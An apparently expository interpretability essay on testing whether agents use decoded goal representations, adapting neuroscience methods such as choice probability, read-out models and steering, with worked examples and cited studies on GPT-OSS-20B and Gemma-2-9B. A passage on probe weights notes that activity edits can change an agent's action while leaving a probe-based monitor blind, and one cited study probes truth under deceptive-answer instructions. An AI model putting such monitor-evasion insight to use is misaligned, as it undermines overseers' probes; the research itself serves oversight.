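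Panniello, Gillon and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, applied the measure to eight mice that learned to lick when a pole touched their whiskers in one position but not in another. Few neurons had significant intersection information while the mice were right at most 55% of the time. Once the mice were right more than 75% of the time, 51–60% of neurons had it, depending on depth in the cortex. In those neurons, the ratio of intersection information to stimulus information peaked above 0.75. As mice improve, their licking follows the pole's position more closely, which could raise intersection information by itself. The researchers therefore also selected trials so that the mice were right 75% of the time at every stage of learning, and intersection information still rose.

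Activity can have positive intersection information even if the agent never reads it. For example, if a unit that the agent never reads copies the goal's side exactly, and the agent goes to that side 75% of the time, the unit has 0.19 bits of intersection information, which is all the information that the goal's side carries about the choice. The ratio of intersection information to stimulus information is more revealing. If two stimuli are equally common and errors are equally common on both, activity that has no relation to the choice once the stimulus is fixed has a ratio of at most (2p − 1)², where p is the share of correct choices. The mice were right 82.7% of the time on their best days, which gives a ceiling of 0.43. Ratios above 0.75 therefore suggest a closer link to the choice, although counting only neurons with significant intersection information inflates the ratios.

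Pica and colleagues argue that activity with no intersection information cannot contribute to the task. This inference is safer for a whole layer than for one unit. If two units indicate the goal only by whether their activity matches, each has zero intersection information by itself, even if the agent relies on the pair.

*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) used the measure to separate encoding from use. Thirty people estimated the source of twelve visual samples. In the main condition, they had to choose a side after the sixth sample. Their parietal cortex encoded later samples precisely even when they contradicted the choice, but the contradictory samples contributed less to the final estimate, which decoding accuracy alone would not have shown.

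In *MINT*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) describe a toolbox for estimating intersection information. They warn that with limited trials, the error can be as large as the true value, so they correct for this bias and compare the result with shuffled data. For large populations, they recommend first reducing the activity to a few dimensions, for example with a decoder. A goal probe's estimate can serve as this reduced activity.

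### Applying the test to a goal probe

To calculate a choice probability for a goal probe, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the goal at one location and collect runs in which the agent has to choose between a left and a right route. Vary everything else, and make the mazes hard enough that the agent takes each route at least 100 times.
2. Train the probe on other mazes, then use it to estimate the goal's column just before the agent chooses. Because the true column is fixed, any variation in the estimate is variation in the probe's error.
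3. Calculate the chance that the estimate from a random run to the right lies farther right than the estimate from a random run to the left.
4. Shuffle the choices among the runs many times and repeat the calculation to find out what chance alone would produce.
5. Repeat this for other goal locations. Before pooling them, subtract each location's mean estimate and divide by its standard deviation, as Britten and colleagues did for each stimulus.

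Suppose the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 squares and lie half a square farther right, on average, when the agent goes right. The choice probability is then 0.57. With 100 runs for each choice, the standard error is about 0.04, so this result could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs for each choice, the standard error falls to about 0.02, which makes the result convincing.

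The best goal location is one that both routes reach in the same number of steps. If the goal is clearly on the left, a confusing maze can make the agent go right by mistake and also shift the probe's estimate to the right, toward the middle of the maze. The two errors then agree even if neither affects the other. When the goal is equally far by both routes, confusion alone gives no reason for the agent's choice and the probe's estimate to lean to the same side. Britten and colleagues argued similarly that lapses of attention did not explain their result, because choice probability was just as strong when the dots had no overall direction and neither answer was more correct.

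The investigator should use the output of the goal probe, rather than search the layer for whatever best predicts the choice. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* found choice probabilities above 0.6 along one direction in the combined activity of MT neurons, but they rarely exceeded 0.5 along the direction that encoded motion. A similar search in an agent could find a strong choice signal that has little to do with the goal. Reporting results for each goal location before pooling them is also useful, because Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, show that choice probability can change with the stimulus.

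### Sources of variation in a deterministic network

A neuron's response to the same dots varies from trial to trial, but a deterministic network computes the same activations every time it receives the same maze. The investigator therefore needs another source of variation, and the choice of source affects what the result can show.

Varying the mazes gives the network the kind of input it normally receives, but all the variation then comes from the input, so the investigator cannot repeat the control with identical dots. For example, a wall to the left of the junction might shift the probe's estimate to the right and also make the right-hand route shorter. To address this, the investigator can compare only mazes in which the routes have the same lengths and the junction has the same surroundings. The investigator can also predict the choice from the walls and the agent's position, then check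 whether adding the probe's error improves the prediction. If a relationship remains, the agent's choices vary with the decoded goal in ordinary mazes, but some unmeasured feature of the mazes could still affect both the choices and the probe's estimate.

Sampling actions repeatedly in the same maze doesn't show whether the agent's choices vary with the decoded goal. An agent that outputs 60% for right and 40% for left will take both routes, but its activations are identical in every run. The probe's estimate therefore never varies, and the choice probability is exactly 0.5, even if the probe reads the activity that sets the 60%. A better decision variable is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which can be computed without sampling. The correlation between this value and the probe's error, across mazes with the same goal, is a choice correlation. It has no sampling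 noise, so it needs fewer runs, but it still depends on variation between mazes.

Language agents are different because they sample many words before they act, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. Once two runs with the same prompt sample different words, both the activity and the choice can differ even though the maze is the same. Comparing such runs is the closest natural equivalent to showing a monkey the same dots again, but the sampled words may already contain the decision.

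The third option, injecting noise, is already an intervention. It involves running the same maze a thousand times and adding a small random vector to one layer's activations each time. Neither the maze nor the choice can have caused this noise, so if the choice varies with it, the layer affects the choice. But, as with any edit, the noise may change the route by altering information about walls. Independent noise in every unit may also produce patterns that never occur normally, while noise with the natural covariance Σ also changes whatever usually varies with the goal signal. Injecting noise therefore supports a stronger claim about the layer than about the goal.

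### Decoded maps in GPT-OSS-20B

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decoded maps from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and these maps allow a related test. The model received each grid as text, with every cell visible, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open space to mazes without loops. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

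Each probe received the model's activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and the coordinates of one cell. It predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or was outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe labeled 75.7% of cells correctly, and a linear probe labeled 39.1% correctly.

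The design of the linear probe may explain part of the gap that the study attributes to the model's nonlinear encoding of the grid. The probe adds a term for the activations to a term for the coordinates, so the activations change a label's score by the same amount in every cell. This makes it poorly suited to maps that change from grid to grid. A linear probe with separate weights for each cell would be a fairer comparison.

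The nonlinear probe often labeled several cells around the true goal as the goal, but the cell it rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true goal. Map accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

For each step, the researchers then took the map decoded from the model's activity before its reasoning, picked the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal, and worked out which moves were optimal on that map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

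| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Truly suboptimal moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The appendix gives the reverse figure, the percentage of moves suboptimal on the decoded map that were optimal on the true grid. This was 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. It was 60.9% on the densest grids and necessarily 100% on grids without obstacles, because every move there was optimal on the true grid.

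Out of 100 moves on the smallest grids, about 1 was optimal only on the decoded map and about 9 only on the true grid. On the largest grids, there were about 13 of each. The decoded map didn't predict the model's moves better than the true grid at any size, although it came close on larger grids. The study suggests this is because picking a single cell each for the agent and the goal discards the map's uncertainty. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if the model relied on a more accurate encoding elsewhere.

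The 57.9% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, which the study does not report. Suppose 80% of steps are easy, and on these the agent's move is always optimal on both the true grid and the map. On the other 20%, the agent picks at random between two moves, and errors in the map make each move equally likely to look best, independently of the agent's pick. The agent's mistakes and the map's errors then both occur on the hard steps, so half of the mistakes will be optimal on the map even though the map has no influence on the agent.

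Shuffling the map's errors would show how much of the 57.9% arises in this way. The investigator would take the errors from one step (how far the decoded agent and goal are from their true cells, and which kinds of walls are missing) and apply them to another step that matches it in grid size, wall density, distance to the goal and number of optimal moves. If the shuffled maps account for 50% of the agent's mistakes, only the remaining 7.9 points are evidence that the agent's errors follow its own map.

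The baseline probably varies a lot between grids. In open space, two of the four moves are usually optimal, so a goal in a random direction makes any given move optimal about half the time. In a maze without loops, only one move is optimal. The reported figures fit this pattern. The decoded map accounted for 88.4% of mistakes at the lowest density where the agent made any, but only 37.4% in mazes without loops.

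To allow for blurred maps, the researchers also considered the 3, 5 or 10 most likely cells for the agent and the goal. More of the model's moves were then optimal on the decoded maps than on the true grid. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it is optimal for any candidate, adding candidates can raise the score but not lower it. If each candidate made a given move optimal half the time, independently of the others, at least one of three would do so 87.5% of the time, and at least one of five 97%. Real candidates lie close together, so the increase is smaller, but near the goal they may lie on every side of the agent and make every move optimal. A fairer test would give the true grid the same number of candidates around the true cells. Alternatively, the researchers could weight each candidate by its probability and measure how much probability this gives to the model's move.

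### Choice signals that follow the decision

Even if choices reliably vary with the decoded goal, the decision may have changed the activity rather than the other way around. Britten and colleagues argued against this explanation because the difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the neurons' response to the dots and then stayed constant. A signal fed back from the decision should have emerged later and grown as the monkey made up its mind.

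Later experiments weakened this argument. In *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect* (Nienborg and Cumming, 2009), two monkeys judged whether a pattern was nearer or farther than a reference. The pattern's depth changed randomly on every video frame, so the researchers could calculate how much each moment of the stimulus influenced the choice. That influence fell substantially over the two-second trial. If choice probability came only from the neurons' effect on the decision, it should have fallen too, but it leveled off after about half a second. Choice probability also fell when larger rewards made the monkeys rely more on the stimulus, although it should have risen. Nienborg and Cumming think the monkeys' expectations or emerging decisions altered how strongly the neurons responded, but they acknowledge that correlations with other neurons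 that do drive the choice might also explain the data.

Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, explain that a correlation between activity and choice can arise because the activity affects the choice, the choice affects the activity, or something else affects both. Observation alone, however many recordings it includes, generally cannot distinguish these cases. The pattern across neurons may not distinguish them either. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* shows that feedback from an animal's beliefs should produce higher choice probabilities in neurons that are more sensitive to the stimulus, the same pattern expected from an optimal read-out without feedback.

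*Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) reports a problem that applies directly to probes. Monkeys judged whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in area VIP had higher choice probabilities than neurons in area MSTd, yet inactivating MSTd affected the monkeys' performance and inactivating VIP did not. In many VIP neurons, choice signals were stronger than signals about the direction of movement. Because the monkeys usually judged correctly, a neuron that fired for rightward choices also seemed to respond more to rightward movement, which guaranteed a choice probability above 0.5. In simulated neurons whose choice and movement signals were unrelated, the mean choice probability was still 0.63.

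A goal probe can go wrong in the same way if it decodes only the agent's next step. Such a probe predicts the choice perfectly when the goal is fixed, so a choice probability close to 1 suggests that the probe may have this fault. Including enough detours in the probe's training mazes avoids the problem. Zaidel and colleagues instead calculated partial correlations, which measure how activity relates to the stimulus with the choice held constant, and to the choice with the stimulus held constant.

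The feedback objection applies more to some agents than to others. In a network like the maze agent, each layer computes its activity from earlier layers, so an action cannot affect the activity that produced it. Earlier actions affect this activity only by changing the agent's position in the picture, which the investigator can hold fixed. But a late layer may encode a move that earlier layers have already determined, and a probe on that layer can detect the move instead of the goal.

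Recurrent agents, such as the ones that play Sokoban, carry activity over from one step to the next. A plan formed on the third step can therefore change what a probe decodes on the fifth, so the probe's estimate may vary with the plan even if the goal signal never influenced the plan. To test for a relationship between the estimate and the route before the plan appears, the investigator should train a second probe to predict the route and use only the steps at which that probe still does no better than chance. The investigator can also adapt Nienborg and Cumming's comparison by briefly moving the goal at different steps and measuring how much each move affects the final route. If later moves affect the route less while the first probe's estimate remains strongly related to it, the later signal probably reflects the decision.

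The objection is strongest for language agents that have already written out their reasoning. If the text says that the next step should be to the right, the model's later activations can encode "right" just from reading it. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe predicted the next move with 41.5% accuracy before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, while the map became harder to decode. A goal signal that predicts the move after the reasoning may therefore just repeat the text. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing the model's moves with maps decoded from before the reasoning. However, the prompt contained only the instructions and the current grid, so these maps cannot explain why the model sometimes moves differently in repeated runs on the same grid.

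An investigator can find out when a language agent settles on a move by cutting off its reasoning at several points and sampling, say, 20 continuations from each. If 19 of the 20 move to the right, the choice is practically settled, and activity from then on provides little evidence about what caused it. Where the continuations still split evenly, the investigator can check whether the probe's error predicts which move later continuations tend to make.

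If a signal comes before a decision, the decision can't have caused it, but something else could have caused both. For example, a habit of going right could shift both the goal estimate and the choice from the first step. A unit that the agent never reads can also predict its choices if its activity varies with that of units the agent does read.

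## Comparing what the probe reads with what the agent reads

How well a unit predicts an agent's choices depends on how strongly the agent reads that unit and on how the unit's activity varies with that of the other units the agent reads. In a simple model of the decision that separates these two influences, a unit may not predict the agent's choices at all, even if the agent relies on it. An investigator therefore has to compare a goal probe's weights with the agent's own to find out whether the agent reads what the probe reads.

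### The linear read-out model

Suppose an agent with activity r goes right when its decision variable d = w·r exceeds a threshold, and left otherwise. The goal is fixed, so all variation in r is nuisance variation, with covariance Σ. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of unit k's activity. The unit's choice correlation, C_k, is the correlation between its activity and d.

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The covariance between unit k and d is the sum of the unit's covariances with every unit in the layer, each multiplied by that unit's read-out weight. This sum is the k-th entry of the vector Σw. The variance of d is wᵀΣw. Dividing gives the formula that Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, use:

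C_k = (Σw)_k / (σ_k √(wᵀΣw))

The unit's own weight appears in only one term of the sum, w_k σ_k². The other terms come from other units, and in a layer with thousands of units they can easily outweigh it.

Neuroscientists usually see an animal's choice but not its decision variable, so they measure choice probability instead. Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, worked out how the two are related. If the unit's activity and d jointly follow a normal distribution and both choices are equally common, then

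CP = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan(C / √(2 − C²))

Chicharro and colleagues later derived an exact formula that holds for any split between the choices and reduces to this one when the split is even. When the choice correlation C is small, the choice probability is roughly 1/2 + 0.45C, so the mean choice probability of 0.55 that Britten and colleagues found in monkeys corresponds to a choice correlation of only 0.11.

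When the agent goes one way more often than the other, the choice probability moves further from 0.5, even if the choice correlation stays the same. By the approximation in *A note on choice and detect probabilities* (Haefner, 2015), the distance from 0.5 grows by about 10% when the agent goes right in 80% of runs, and by about 22% when it goes right in 90%. An investigator who compares goal locations should correct for this. Otherwise, a unit may seem to matter more for goals far to one side only because the agent rarely goes the other way.

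Chicharro and colleagues point out that the step from choice correlation to choice probability holds whether the activity affects the decision or the decision affects the activity. The formula for C_k in terms of w, however, assumes that influence runs only from the units to the decision, so any feedback from the decision will distort read-out weights inferred with the formula.

### Two agents for which choice probability is misleading

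Agents A and B each have two units. With the goal fixed, every unit has a variance of 1, and the correlation between an agent's two units is 0.8.

In agent A, each unit rises by 1 on average when the goal moves one square to the right, so f' = (1, 1). The agent reads only unit 1, so w = (1, 0). Then Σw = (1, 0.8) and the variance of d is 1, which gives unit 2 a choice correlation of 0.8 and a choice probability of 0.88. Yet no change to unit 2 could change the agent's choice. Unit 2 predicts the choice only because it tends to be high when unit 1 is high.

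In agent B, only unit 1 carries the goal, so f' = (1, 0), and the read-out weights are w = (1, −0.8). Unit 2 is useful because it shares much of unit 1's nuisance variation. For example, both might respond to a nearby wall. Subtracting 0.8 times unit 2 removes the shared part and reduces the standard deviation of d from 1 to 0.6. Here Σw = (0.36, 0), so unit 2 has a choice correlation of zero and a choice probability of 0.5. When unit 2 is high, its negative weight lowers d, but unit 1 also tends to be high, which raises d by the same amount on average.

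| Unit | Read-out weight | Choice correlation | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Agent A, unit 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Agent B, unit 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Agent B, unit 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.50 |

The unit that agent A ignores has a higher choice probability than either of the units that agent B reads. Agent B's exact cancellation is a plausible result of training. A weight of −0.8 makes d as precise as possible, so training that rewards accurate choices would push the weight toward that value.

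Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated agent A's situation on a larger scale. Half of their 1,000 simulated neurons preferred leftward movement and half preferred rightward movement. The decision used only 500 of them. The other 500 still had choice probabilities different from chance as long as their noise was correlated with the first 500's. In another simulation, they removed the correlations between the two groups, and the second group's choice probabilities then reflected its read-out weights. They moved away from 0.5 as the weights grew, and fell below 0.5 when the decision treated a neuron's activity as evidence against its preferred direction.

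The researchers wanted to explain a strange pattern in monkeys. Some neurons prefer one direction of self-motion when the monkey sees the motion and the opposite direction when it feels the motion through its sense of balance. When the monkeys judged their direction by sight, these neurons tended to fire more before choices against their visual preference. Both simulations could roughly reproduce this, so the choice probabilities alone were not enough to choose between the explanations. Gu and colleagues favor the one based on read-out weights because it fits other features of the neurons and the monkeys' behavior much better.

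In large populations, choice probability is even less informative about a single unit's weight. If units vary independently, the squares of their choice correlations add up to 1, so at most about 80 of them could have a choice probability of 0.55. Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, notes that a piece of cortex about the size of one column may contain 100,000 to 150,000 neurons, so an electrode lowered into it would be very unlikely to hit one of those 80. But neuroscientists regularly find such neurons, which suggests that the neurons do not vary independently.

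Correlations explain this. Suppose that d is the average activity of one large pool of units minus that of another, and all the units have the same variance. Haefner shows that the choice probability then depends only on the difference between the average correlation within a pool and that between pools. The choice correlation is the square root of half this difference. A difference of 0.025 therefore gives a choice probability of 0.55 whether each pool contains a thousand units or a million, even though each unit's weight is a thousand times smaller in the larger pools. Parker concludes that the size of a neuron's decision-related signal is not a secure basis for inferring its contribution to the decision.

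### Inferring the read-out from choices

An investigator who knows Σ can invert the formula for choice correlation to recover the read-out weights, and so identify the units that each agent reads. Multiplying each C_k by σ_k gives a vector proportional to Σw, and multiplying that vector by the inverse of Σ gives the weights up to an overall scale. For agent A, the choice correlations (1, 0.8) give weights proportional to (1, 0). For agent B, (0.6, 0) gives weights proportional to (1, −0.8).

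The result depends on a precise estimate of Σ. If the investigator puts the correlation between agent A's units at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the same calculation gives unit 2 about 23% of unit 1's weight. In a network this small, the mistake would be obvious, because a unit with a choice correlation of 1 must be the only one that the agent reads. But the maze agent's middle layer has 32,768 activations, so Σ has about 537 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 5,000 mazes has no inverse.

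Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe the same problem in brains, where the number of covariances grows faster than the number of measurements. They argue that researchers can still estimate how much the decision depends on the few patterns of shared activity that vary the most. If the decision depended mainly on patterns that hardly vary, only a tiny fraction of each neuron's variation would reach it, and choice correlations would be too small to measure. Since they are measurable, the decision probably depends mainly on the patterns that vary the most. The same reasoning could apply to the main patterns of variation in an artificial layer, but only if the choice correlations there are found to be large enough.

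The recording also has to include every unit that the agent reads. An investigator who recorded only unit 2 of agent A would attribute the whole decision to that unit. In an artificial network, recording an entire layer is easy, but goal information may bypass that layer through a skip connection or through memory from an earlier step.

### Testing whether the read-out is optimal

A less demanding question is whether the agent makes the best possible linear use of the goal information in its activity. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f'. With these weights, Σw is proportional to f', so the correlations between units drop out of the formula for C_k:

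C_k = θ / θ_k

Here θ_k = σ_k / f'_k is the unit's threshold, the distance the goal must move to shift the unit's average activity by one standard deviation. The behavioral threshold, θ, is the distance the goal must move to shift the average of d by one standard deviation. An agent choosing between two goal locations that far apart is right about 68% of the time. Haefner and colleagues developed a test of optimal weights that does not require knowing the correlations, and Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues used the version above.

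For example, suppose a unit's average activity rises by 0.5 per square and its standard deviation is 2, so its threshold is 2/0.5 = 4 squares. If the agent's behavioral threshold is 1.5 squares and it reads the layer optimally, the unit's choice correlation should be 1.5/4 = 0.375. A measured correlation of 0.1 would mean that the agent's choices follow this unit much less than they would with an optimal read-out.

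Agent B passes the test. Its behavioral threshold is 0.6 squares and unit 1's threshold is 1 square, so unit 1 should have a choice correlation of 0.6, and it does. Unit 2 carries no goal information, so its threshold is infinite and its predicted choice correlation is zero. Agent A fails the test. Its behavioral threshold and both units' thresholds are 1 square, so unit 2 should have a choice correlation of 1, but its actual choice correlation is 0.8. Ignoring unit 2 raises agent A's threshold only slightly, since giving both units equal weight would lower it from 1 to 0.95 squares.

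A unit can match the prediction even if the agent never reads it. Suppose unit 2 is a copy of unit 1 with independent noise of variance 1 added. The best read-out gives unit 2 zero weight because it adds only noise. Yet unit 2's threshold is 1.41 times that of unit 1, and its choice correlation is 0.71, exactly as the test predicts. Its choice probability is 0.83. The test therefore assesses the read-out as a whole, not the role of any single unit.

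The test is especially useful to neuroscientists because they can record the neurons one at a time. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) explain that comparing the animal's performance with that of an ideal observer of its neurons would instead require recording many or even all of the relevant neurons at once. They report that recordings from the vestibular system, which senses balance and self-motion, are consistent with a near-optimal read-out.

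The test is less suitable for an agent navigating a maze. A monkey reporting a stimulus should respond only to that stimulus, but a maze agent should respond to walls as well as to the goal. If it goes right because the left-hand route is blocked, this adds variation to d that is unrelated to the goal's side. Choice correlations will then generally be lower than θ / θ_k, even if the agent uses the goal well. A low result is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the goal, unless the investigator first removes the variation in d caused by the walls.

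The test can also be inconclusive because of how the activity encodes the goal. If two units indicate the goal only by whether their activity matches, neither unit alone carries information about the goal or correlates with the choice. This satisfies the formula but doesn't reveal anything about the pair. Yang and colleagues extend the test to nonlinear combinations, such as the product of two units' activities. More informative combinations should correlate more strongly with the choice. In monkeys that judged which of two distributions a tilted pattern came from, V1 recordings were consistent with near-optimal use of such combinations.

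### Why probe weights differ from the signal direction

Suppose an investigator probes agent A by averaging its two units, which is also the best linear estimate of the goal. Three edits show how the probe and the agent can come apart:

| Edit to agent A | Change in the probe's estimate | Change in d |
|---|---|---|
| Raise unit 2 by 2 | 1 square right | 0 |
| Raise both units by 1 | 1 square right | +1 |
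| Raise unit 1 by 1 and lower unit 2 by 1 | None | +1 |

Really moving the goal by one square raises both units by 1, so only the middle edit reproduces it. Moving the units in opposite directions affects the action as much as a real change of goal would but leaves the probe's estimate unchanged, so a monitoring system based on this probe would miss it.

In ordinary runs, the probe predicts agent A's choices almost perfectly, although half of its weight is on a unit that the agent ignores. With the goal fixed, the probe's estimate has a correlation of 0.95 with d and a choice probability of 0.97. The difference between what the probe reads and what the agent reads becomes clear only when something breaks the usual correlation between the units.

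A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to where the goal information is. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe and colleagues, 2014) warns that the weights of decoders, such as probes, can lead to wrong conclusions about where a signal comes from.

Agent B shows why. The best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f', or (1, −0.8), so it puts a large weight on a unit that contains no goal information, in order to cancel noise. A unit with plenty of goal information can also have a weight of zero, as the noisy copy of unit 1 did.

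Whether this matters depends on what the investigator wants to know. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. Someone building a device that lets a paralyzed patient communicate mainly needs accurate predictions, and a backward model's weights are fine for that.

Multiplying the weights of the best linear probe by Σ recovers the signal direction, f'. For agent B, this turns (1, −0.8) into (0.36, 0), which points along unit 1 alone. The k-th entry of the result is the covariance between unit k and the probe's estimate when the goal is fixed. The formula for choice correlation also multiplies the agent's weights, w, by Σ, so the optimality test checks whether Σw points in the same direction as f'. This method of recovering f' works only if the probe is close to the best linear one. Otherwise, fitting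 an encoder to measure f' directly is safer.

The weights also depend on how the investigator trains the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* varied the penalty that keeps the weights small in a logistic regression probe for whether statements are true. The probe's accuracy on its training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed. Their overlap with the unpenalized probe's top 30, measured as the shared features divided by all the features on either list, was 0.62 with a weak penalty and 0.07 with a strong one. Investigators can therefore reach very different conclusions about which features matter from probes that fit the training data about equally well.

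### Which direction to steer along

To test whether an agent uses an encoded goal, the investigator should steer along the signal direction rather than along the probe's weights. In the linear model, adding the signal direction f' to the activity changes d by w·f', which is how much d changes when the goal moves by one square, whatever the agent's read-out weights w are. Adding the probe's weights v changes d by w·v, which could be larger, smaller or opposite in sign.

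For example, suppose an agent has activity like agent B's but reads only unit 1. The best linear probe still has weights (1, −0.8). To move the probe's estimate by one square along its own weights, the investigator has to raise unit 1 by 0.61 and lower unit 2 by 0.49. This changes d by only 0.61, so the investigator might conclude that the agent only partly uses the goal. Steering along f' raises unit 1 by 1 and changes both the estimate and d by 1. It also leaves unit 2 unchanged, which matters if other parts of the network read that unit to detect walls.

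Steering along the read-out weights w would change d the most for an edit of a given size. But the edit may not resemble a change of goal. In agent A, it would raise unit 1 and leave unit 2 unchanged, while a real change of goal raises both. The result would show that the investigator can control the action through this layer, but not that the agent responds to the encoded goal.

The estimate of the signal direction f' can be misleading if the mazes being compared differ in more than their goals. For instance, if the agent's next step changes along with the goal, steering along f' might change the action by altering what the agent represents about the step rather than the goal. The investigator can avoid most such problems by estimating f' from mazes that have the same walls and call for the same next step but have different goals.

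To shift the agent to a distant goal, the investigator should add the difference between the average activity for the new goal and for the old one, f(g₂) − f(g₁). Adding a large multiple of f' is usually wrong. In the maze agent's cheese-following channels, for example, moving the cheese ten squares makes a bright spot disappear in one place and appear in another, which is not ten times the change for one square.

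### Activity that later stages do not read

In agent A, the later stages don't read unit 2. In most networks, the activity that the later stages ignore doesn't correspond to particular units. Agent B, for example, reads both of its units, but raising unit 1 by 0.8 and unit 2 by 1 leaves d unchanged. Silencing units one at a time would never reveal that the agent ignores this combined change.

If the next layer begins by computing weighted sums Wr of the activity r, any edit δ to r for which Wδ = 0 has no effect on that layer. When a layer of 1,000 units feeds 200 units, there are at least 800 independent directions like this. The probe reads all 1,000 dimensions, so it can decode a goal from activity that doesn't affect the next layer.

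Neuroscientists have found similar selectivity between brain areas. Semedo and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, recorded simultaneously from V1 and the neighboring visual area V2 in macaques and used V1 activity to predict fluctuations in V2. Only a few patterns of V1 activity were related to those fluctuations, and they were not the ones that accounted for the largest shared fluctuations within V1. The researchers call the space of these few patterns a communication subspace. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the rest of V1's activity has no effect on V2. V1 also sends signals to other areas. Still, the results suggest that the most prominent activity in an area is not necessarily what the next area responds to.

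With an artificial network, the investigator can check this by training the probe on Wr instead of r. If no probe can decode the goal from Wr, the next layer doesn't receive it from this one. If a probe still can, the goal reaches the next layer, though the network may use it only to estimate reward. In many language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, that all later layers can read. A later layer may use a direction that an earlier one ignores, so the check has to cover every later layer.

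### Gradients as an estimate of the read-out

Investigators with access to an artificial network's weights can calculate its read-out instead of inferring it from the network's choices. They take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of going right and left, m, and calculate its gradient, which gives the change in m for a small change in each unit's activity. In the linear model, with m in place of d, the gradient is w, which is (1, 0) for agent A and (1, −0.8) for agent B, so it identifies the units that each agent reads. One backward pass gives the gradient for a whole layer and doesn't require an estimate of Σ.

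In a nonlinear network, the gradient describes the read-out only near the current activity, so it can differ from one maze to the next. It also fails where later units saturate. Suppose a later unit's output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for any larger input. If the input is 3, the gradient is 0, but setting the input to 0 would lower the output by 1. Averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to 3 solves the problem in this example. The gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3, and multiplying that by the input change of 3 gives the correct output change of 1.

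A large gradient can also mislead if the unit's activity hardly ever changes. To estimate how much a unit contributes to the agent's response to the goal, the investigator should multiply the unit's average gradient by the change in its activity when the goal moves. If the goal affects m only through this layer, and the gradient is averaged along the straight line between the two activity patterns, the contributions of all the layer's units add up to the actual change in m. The investigator can then calculate how much of that change comes from the activity that the probe reads.

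*Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) ranks the 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features of one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in two ways, which allows a comparison of probe weights with gradients. The model had to judge factual statements as true or false under instructions to answer deceptively. One ranking is by alignment with a truth probe, and the other is by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. This overlap of about 12% is small, but far more than chance would produce.

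Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. The abstract gives a flip rate of up to 27% for the shared features, but that comes from removing 54 of them, so 13% is the fairer comparison.

The gap also appeared in repeated runs, although it was smaller in some. Across five random seeds with 23 shared features, the rates were 10.5% for shared features, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Another set of runs with five seeds compared several ways to choose 16 features:

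| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe and strength of activity | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Size of gradient alone | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Gradients alone did no better than alignment alone. The researchers suggest that some features with large gradients are nearly inactive, push the answer in the wrong direction, or matter only for activity that the model never produces. They also averaged the absolute value of the gradient, which discards its sign.

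The researchers chose the best set in the table without gradients, using each feature's contribution to the probe's output. That contribution depends on how active the feature is as well as how well it aligns with the probe. Removing these 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. The failure therefore came from judging features by the probe's weights alone. For a goal probe, the investigator should likewise rank features by how much they change the estimate when the goal moves, rather than by their weights.

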